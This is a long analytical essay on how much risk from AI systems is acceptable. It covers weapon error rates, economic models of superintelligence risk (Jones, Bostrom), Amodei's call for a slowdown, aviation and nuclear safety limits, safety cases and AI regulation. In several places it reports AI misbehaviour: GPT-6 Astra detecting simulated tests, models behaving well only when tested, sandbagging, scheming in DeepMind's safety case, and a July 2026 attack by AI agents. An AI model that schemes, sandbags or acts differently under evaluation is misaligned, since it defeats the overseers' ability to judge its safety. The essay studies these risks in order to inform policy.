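Results from a test range can be very misleading about how a weapon will perform in war, even if its error rates are the same in both. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. When the army tests it on equal numbers of each, about 99% of the people it identifies as fighters really are fighters. In a town where only 1% of people are fighters, that share falls to about 49%. After a few weeks the fighters change how they dress and carry their rifles, and the weapon recognises only half of them. If it still mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters, the share falls to about 34%.

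| | Test range | Town | Town after fighters adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Civilians present | 500 | 990 | 990 |
| Fighters attacked | 475 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Civilians attacked | 5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Civilians as a share of those attacked | 1% | 51% | 66% |

Most of the damage comes from the mix of people in the town, and fighters have long adapted by hiding among civilians. An army should therefore test a weapon for the mix of fighters and civilians it expects to find, and work out beforehand how few fighters there can be before the weapon does more harm than good.

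Evidence also goes out of date as the enemy adapts. By the zero-failure rule, it takes about 3,000 attacks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are mistaken. At 100 attacks a month, that takes two and a half years. If the enemy changes tactics every month, most of those attacks will be weak evidence of how reliable the weapon is against the latest tactics. The army could get results much faster by running the software on battlefield recordings and noting whom it would have attacked. But the fighters in those recordings were hiding from people, and they may hide differently once they know software is looking for them.

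Even in war, an army may never learn whether the people its weapon killed were fighters, especially if nobody can reach the place afterwards. It has the same problem with people its soldiers killed, so it may have no human baseline to compare the weapon with. The survey Arkin cites counted mistreatment that soldiers admitted to, not how often they shot the wrong person, so it doesn't provide that baseline.

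Paying people to try to defeat the weapon would give better evidence. The army could measure how long a new team of testers takes to find a trick that works, and how long operators take to notice and stop it. If testers take 14 days to find each new trick and operators take 3 days to stop it, the weapon is vulnerable about 18% of the time (3/17). If operators also take 14 days, it's vulnerable half the time. So stopping tricks quickly can matter as much as making the weapon hard to fool. But real enemies may be better than the testers, and one trick might work on every copy of the weapon at once.

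An army can also limit the harm without knowing the failure rate. If a weapon can attack only five targets before a person must renew its permission, an unforeseen fault can cause each copy to make at most five mistaken attacks before someone has a chance to stop it. The military disadvantage is that a weapon that loses radio contact would have to stop after its fifth attack. The limit would also be useless if the operator renewed permission automatically, as the automated replies to GPT-6 Astra did.

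Missile defence needs this kind of limit less because its mistakes usually do less harm. An enemy can use decoys to make it waste interceptors, and people can die if the defenders run out. But an enemy who fools a weapon that targets people can make it kill civilians, and may want to do so because the army that launched the weapon would get the blame.

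## How much risk of catastrophe the benefits could justify

Several companies are trying to build *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. It could cure most diseases and make everyone much richer. But if its aims differed from ours and nobody could stop it, the damage might be permanent, and in the worst case everyone would die. An army can withdraw a weapon that kills the wrong people, and a city can take a dangerous taxi fleet off its streets, but there might be no second attempt if superintelligence went wrong.

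### The break-even risk

Let B be the benefit if all goes well, L the loss if there is a catastrophe, and p the chance of a catastrophe. On average, deploying the system is worth

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Never deploying it is worth zero, so deploying is better than that when

p < B / (B + L)

If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, then B is 1, L is 99 and the break-even risk is 1%.

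A risk below this limit doesn't mean that people should deploy the system today, because the formula compares deploying only with never deploying. Suppose a delay would lower p by d and cost c, for example because people would go without the benefits in the meantime. Waiting is better than deploying now when

d × (B + L) > c

With the same figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points justifies a delay that loses up to a tenth of the benefit (0.001 × 100 = 0.1). If the risk is 0.9%, deploying now has an expected value of 0.1 (1 − 0.9). A delay that cut the risk to 0.4% but lost a fifth of the benefit would raise the expected value to 0.4 (0.8 − 0.4). In this example, a regulator who approved the system as soon as its risk fell below the 1% limit would lose three-quarters of the expected value available from waiting.

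The formulas are simple, but people disagree enormously about B and L.

### Jones: growth against extinction

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. With a 1% risk of death, the expected loss is therefore about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using AI for another year. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once.

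Even at 1%, people should eventually stop using the AI, because extra money matters less as they get richer and they have more to lose by dying. How soon they should stop depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If someone's income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3. When γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

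In Jones's second model, the only risk of extinction comes when society adopts the AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| What the AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

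When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life, so when γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify more risk because the gain is in years of life, which extinction also takes away. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone who wants AI mainly for economic growth should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to prevent most deaths from disease.

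Jones's calculations leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, though he accepts that waiting might be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases where it was not in the original.

### Bostrom: surgery for a fatal disease

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day without it.

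In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. B is then 1,360 years and L is 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The acceptable risk falls a long way once waiting is possible. In Bostrom's model, waiting helps as long as safety research lowers the risk faster than people are dying. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

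(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch at a risk of about 19%. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it is about 3%. Starting from a risk of 50%, these waits take 9.4 and 3.9 years.

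Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over time (1/40 a year), but about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are young enough to survive the next decade. With 0.8%, the formula gives a launch risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20% and research removed a tenth of it each year, the best wait would be roughly ten years, even allowing for today's population getting older, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

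Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, by assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. This lengthens most waits only slightly. But he assumes so little risk aversion that a person in his model would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double her remaining years, a gamble most people would probably refuse.

Jones gives less weight to distant years, which explains most of the gap between the two papers. If AI in Jones's second model extended life expectancy to 1,400 years, the largest risk worth taking with γ at 2 would be about 50%, compared with 93% without the discount on later years.

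Bostrom suggests developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk is 20% today, the best pause in his model is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, the best launch date would be about four and a half years earlier.

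In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but Häggström's reading seems to describe the model's usual results fairly.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom left future generations for later work, but including them can greatly reduce the risk that the benefits justify. Suppose 1,000 people will be born for each person alive today, and each will live 80 years with or without superintelligence. Extinction would then eliminate about 80,000 years of life per person alive today instead of 40, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to under 2%.

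But if superintelligence would let those future people live 1,400 years too, the benefit grows, and the break-even risk rises back to 94%. Jones found the same pattern. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

The 94% figure again comes from comparing launching with never launching. Suppose the risk is 25% today and people are considering a ten-year delay. On Bostrom's assumptions, the delay is good for people alive now only if it brings the risk below about 4.5%. Future people would lose almost nothing from the delay but everything from extinction, so if all 1,000 of them count, lowering the risk by 0.02 percentage points is enough to justify it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction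 less likely. Someone who cares about future people may therefore strongly want superintelligence and still accept a long delay.

### Odds that nobody can measure

All these calculations need a value for p, which nobody can measure. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the risk is below 1% would take about 300 launches without a catastrophe, and a failed launch might kill everyone. Expert estimates vary too widely to replace measurement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom criticises, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

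One reply is that a decision may not need an exact figure. If the break-even risk is 1%, someone who is sure that the true risk is above 2% can oppose deployment without knowing whether it is 5% or 50%. When the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even risk, the high ones usually matter more. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, so deployment is not yet justified. But if further research could show which figure was right, people could deploy the system if the risk was 0.1%, for a net gain of 90% of the benefit. There is an even chance of that result, so the research would be worth a delay that lost up to 45% of the benefit.

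Bostrom models research of this kind. In one version, people begin with no idea which of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, is the true risk, and they repeatedly test the system before deciding whether to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In some others, testing shortens the wait because good results let people launch sooner.

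The model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail the tests. GPT-6 Astra often noticed signs that its tests were simulated, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at this. If it behaved well only during tests, a long run of good results would be very weak evidence of safety.

### People who never agreed

A heart patient decides for herself whether to accept the risks of surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be accepting its risks on behalf of everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

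Their interests also conflict. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone in her early eighties, with roughly a 6% chance of dying this year, should want to launch today if the risk is below 36%. For someone of about 50, with a 0.4% chance of dying, the threshold is 3%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain most from an early launch, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst-off is a reason to move faster. But they might still refuse, and having less to lose doesn't make their consent unnecessary, just as a surgeon still needs a poor patient's consent to operate.

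The people who make the decision may also accept too much risk on everyone else's behalf. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept a higher one.

The usual reply is that nobody has consented to waiting either. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year delay might have preferred to take the risk. Since people will never agree unanimously on either course, requiring everyone's consent would rule out both. This is a good argument against giving each person a veto, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide.

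Another reply, similar to the German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination, is that a risk can be fair if it leaves everyone better off in expectation. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch with a 10% risk of extinction would do so for nearly everyone. But researchers test vaccines before governments require them, and nobody has shown that AI can give anyone 1,400 years of life.

### Losing the chance to learn

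Airlines became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its planes and procedures, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Jones's model does not account for this difference. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both. Jones acknowledges that many people would want to be more careful about extinction. They have good reason to be, since the survivors of the smaller disaster could find out what went wrong and rebuild.

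Refusing to deploy AI can also do irreversible harm, because people may die while waiting for it. Bostrom also worries that a temporary ban might become permanent. But a society that has waited too long can usually still decide to deploy it.

People can also learn from smaller failures first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents gave companies a warning without killing anyone. How useful such warnings are depends on whether stronger systems fail in similar ways. A more capable system might hide its intentions, giving no clear warning until nobody could stop it.

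### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

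Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argues that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom, he thinks time for research is most valuable once researchers have relevant systems to study. He adds that a slowdown would give the public time to debate how to use the technology, which partly addresses the objection about consent.

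Amodei doesn't put a number on the risk, but the waiting formula shows roughly how much a delay must reduce it to be worthwhile. About 124 million people will die in the next two years, or 1.5% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in time to save them all and give them 1,400 years each. Even then, a two-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, that means removing about a seventh of it. Amodei's judgement therefore seems reasonable if the risk is anywhere near that high and companies use the time for safety. If the risk is already below 1.5%, only the interests of future people, or harms short of extinction, could justify the delay.

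Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

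Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. He also notes that some people took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from challengers, but that doesn't affect whether it would make AI safer.

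The more serious worry is that a badly designed slowdown could increase the risk. For example, Bostrom says that work could move to less careful developers or to the military, or that chips could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. Amodei shares part of this worry and wants to limit China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

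In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that developers' choices can make the risk very small. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and suggested instead that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

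Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, though these are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown lasting many years. If China refused and raced ahead, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

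Amodei and Lifland both think delay is worthwhile, but they disagree widely about how fast safety research will progress. If research halves the risk each year, a 10% risk would fall to 2.5% in two years and below 1% in under three and a half. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the same 10% risk would still be about 8% after two years and would take about 22 years to fall below 1%.

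## Who sets the limit and how it is written

Jones and Bostrom tried to work out how much risk people should accept. For a limit to work, someone must also write it in a form that engineers can test and a regulator can enforce. Aviation and nuclear power have had such limits for decades, and people writing rules for AI often use these industries as models.

### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an American airliner before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can show that the aircraft's systems are safe enough, which means that failures with worse effects must be rarer.

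| Type of failure | Possible effect | Highest average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure applies to each possible catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. It goes back to the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up the chance of every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

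1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So the figure depends on an old accident rate and a round number. If an airliner had 100 such faults, each at the limit, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one catastrophic failure a year. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test a complete system to this standard, but engineers can test its parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. For example, an aircraft might have two flight computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and crash only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash in any given hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both computers, such as a flooded equipment bay, the chance rises to about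 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it seems. Nor is it enough to meet the figure if experience shows that the failure can happen. For complex systems that run on software, the FAA also looks at how carefully the manufacturer designed and checked them, because the usual calculations may not cover design mistakes. (It doesn't think anyone can yet put useful numbers on pilots' mistakes either.)

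This method would be hard to apply to a large AI model, which has no separate parts with known failure rates. Participants in a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit also thought it would be difficult to set limits like those for aircraft, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

The FAA's figures are guidance, and a manufacturer may use another way to show that its aircraft is safe. But the regulation behind them is law, and the manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before it can sell the aircraft. When there is little data on a new kind of system, the FAA wants extra caution in the design or the analysis, which the manufacturer can relax after experience in service. The Families for Safe Streets framework instead starts with a smaller margin. But an airliner can't start with a small pilot project, because it carries hundreds of people from its first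 commercial flight.

### Britain's three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, first published its limits for nuclear risk in February 1988, on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation. HSE believed that the public should have an accurate account of such risks, though some people thought that discussing them in public would only provoke objections. In 2001 HSE extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

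HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British nuclear limits in terms of a person's yearly chance of being killed. They are 1 in 10,000, above which the risk is unacceptable, and 1 in a million, below which it is broadly acceptable.

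In the middle band, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, a chemical plant might have 2,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. On average, one of them would die this way every 25 years. New valves that halve the risk for 25 years would prevent half a death. The plant would probably have to fit them if they cost £500,000, or £1 million per death prevented, but could refuse if they cost £500 million.

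The bands are enforceable because an inspector can ask what else the plant could have done, even when its risk is well below 1 in 10,000. HSE matches its response to the size of the risk and the seriousness of the breach.

However, HSE expects companies to deal only with hazards that are reasonably foreseeable. That is sensible for a factory, which could otherwise spend its whole budget on remote possibilities, but it could excuse some of the strangest failures of AI. Others would still be foreseeable. The hospitals can't say which large bleeds the headache program will miss, but they know it will miss some and can plan for that.

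### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The aviation and nuclear limits are both *risk thresholds*, which state how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For AI, Koessler and colleagues give the example that a system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. If a model reaches it, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or not release the model.

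Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about. But they think nobody can yet estimate risk reliably enough to base decisions directly on the estimates. They recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

Here is how that could work, with invented figures. A regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by at most 0.1 percentage points. The developer expects 200 criminal groups a year to try to use the model. Its safeguards stop 99% of them, and tests suggest that each group that gets through would have a 1% chance of success. The added risk is about

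200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the limit. With these safeguards, the developer could release only models that give a group a chance of 0.05% or less, so that becomes the capability threshold. To release the more capable model, it would need safeguards that stop 99.95% of the groups.

The calculation also shows why developers prefer capability thresholds. They can test what a model does in a simulated network, but they have to guess how many criminals will try to misuse it. If each of the three inputs is a third of its true value, the true risk is 27 times the estimate.

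*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that thresholds are hard to set partly because AI risk is still poorly understood. That is a good reason not to rely on a precise risk estimate, but it doesn't justify failing to say how much risk would be too much. Without a risk threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a developer chose its capability threshold because models below it are safe enough or because a stricter threshold would have delayed a product.

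Some developers measure only the risk that their model adds to what is already available, and this baseline can rise with each release. If every new model may add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases could raise it to 2.6 times its original level without anyone breaking the rule.

### How a safety case works

Since one number can't establish that an AI system is safe, some developers have begun to write *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospitals could build one for the headache program like this:

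1. **State the claim.** For the next year, the program will miss no more than 25 of every 1,000 bleeds in adults who come to these hospitals with a headache.
2. **Describe the system and its setting.** This includes the software version, the scanners, and what the staff do with each answer.
3. **Break the claim into parts.** The program meets the target on past scans, future scans will resemble past ones, and staff will notice quickly if its performance gets worse.
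4. **Give evidence for each part.** The hospitals might use test results, a comparison of old and new patients, and a drill in which someone secretly makes the program fail.
5. **Look for reasons the argument could be wrong.** Safety engineers call these *defeaters*. A new scanner is one, because it could make future scans unlike past ones.
6. **Deal with each defeater.** The hospitals could test the program on the new scanner or exclude that scanner from the claim. If some doubt remains, a named person has to accept it.
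7. **Say when the case expires.** A software update or a change in the patients would require a new one.

The main advantage of such an argument over a test score is that critics can see which step to attack. If the three parts of step 3 are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the argument has only an 86% chance of holding, even though each part looks convincing by itself.

### Testing Google DeepMind's argument

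In a published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claims that the model can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled people could. In DeepMind's tests, the model did not show enough of these abilities.

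For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found that it never defines "severe harm". DeepMind has written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the company must at least say what its own claim covers. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

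The reviewers' most interesting objection is that an AI may not need stealth to do severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. (The Knight loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.) Ordinary checks failed to prevent either incident. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could escape notice, but they do undermine DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm.

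The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in use. DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers thought that for decisions with such high stakes, behavioural tests can't be enough by themselves when nobody understands the model's inner workings. They also wanted evidence about how the company develops and supervises the model.

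The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe. They had little contact with DeepMind, which might have had good but unpublished answers to some of their doubts. Their review appeared about ten months after the model's documentation. An outside review can influence the decision to deploy a model only if the reviewers get access much earlier.

Even a good safety case is of little use if the person who approves the model doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this will become common as companies hurry and let AI write the documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what the system will do, and say what would change their minds. They designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

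They also point out that AI developers don't give customers a safety case for the underlying model. A hospital that builds its program on another company's model has to argue that the whole system is safe without knowing much about its most important part.

### What developers have promised

Twelve AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from AI research and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

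All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. HSE's focus on foreseeable hazards would help least with those risks. It was often unclear who could stop a release, and seven got no marks for internal audits.

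These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would score poorly. The graders also partly set their own standard, which builds on earlier work by one of the co-authors. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more than they do.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their promises without a clear explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its framework and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

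The argument for this change is that if one of several equally advanced companies stops, the others may carry on, and the most careful company loses its influence. But the limit then depends on what rivals do as well as on how dangerous the model is. If every company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, when each has the strongest reason to take risks.

### From promises to law

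California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break it. The law defines a catastrophe partly by numbers, such as more than $1 billion of damage from one incident, but sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break that promise, so the law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks unless regulators also judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

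The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, but the models aren't banned. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's largest fine would be less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's would be $300 million.

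The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that ignores it.

| Rule | Who chooses the limit | Number | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Regulator | 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | The FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft |
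| Britain's bands | Regulator | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk, or stop if it is unacceptable |
| Developers' frameworks | Developer | Usually none for risk | Stronger safeguards or a pause, often at the developer's discretion |
| California's SB-53 | Developer, in its own framework | No maximum risk | A fine if the developer breaks its framework |
| EU AI Act | Legislature | 10²⁵ calculations, but no maximum risk | Extra duties, with fines for breaking them |

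### Who should decide

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is separate from estimating how much risk a system poses. Developers know most about their models, but they profit from releasing them while other people bear much of the risk, so they are a poor choice to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set it. A legislature could give the regulator clear authority by deciding how much risk the public should bear, and let the regulator update the capability thresholds as models change.

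Regulators would still depend on developers for much of their information, so someone independent has to check it. Outside auditors can do this only if they have enough access and the developer can't try several auditors and publish only the best result. If each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that can try all five has a 67% chance of getting it passed. If the regulator picks one auditor and sees the result, the chance is 20%.
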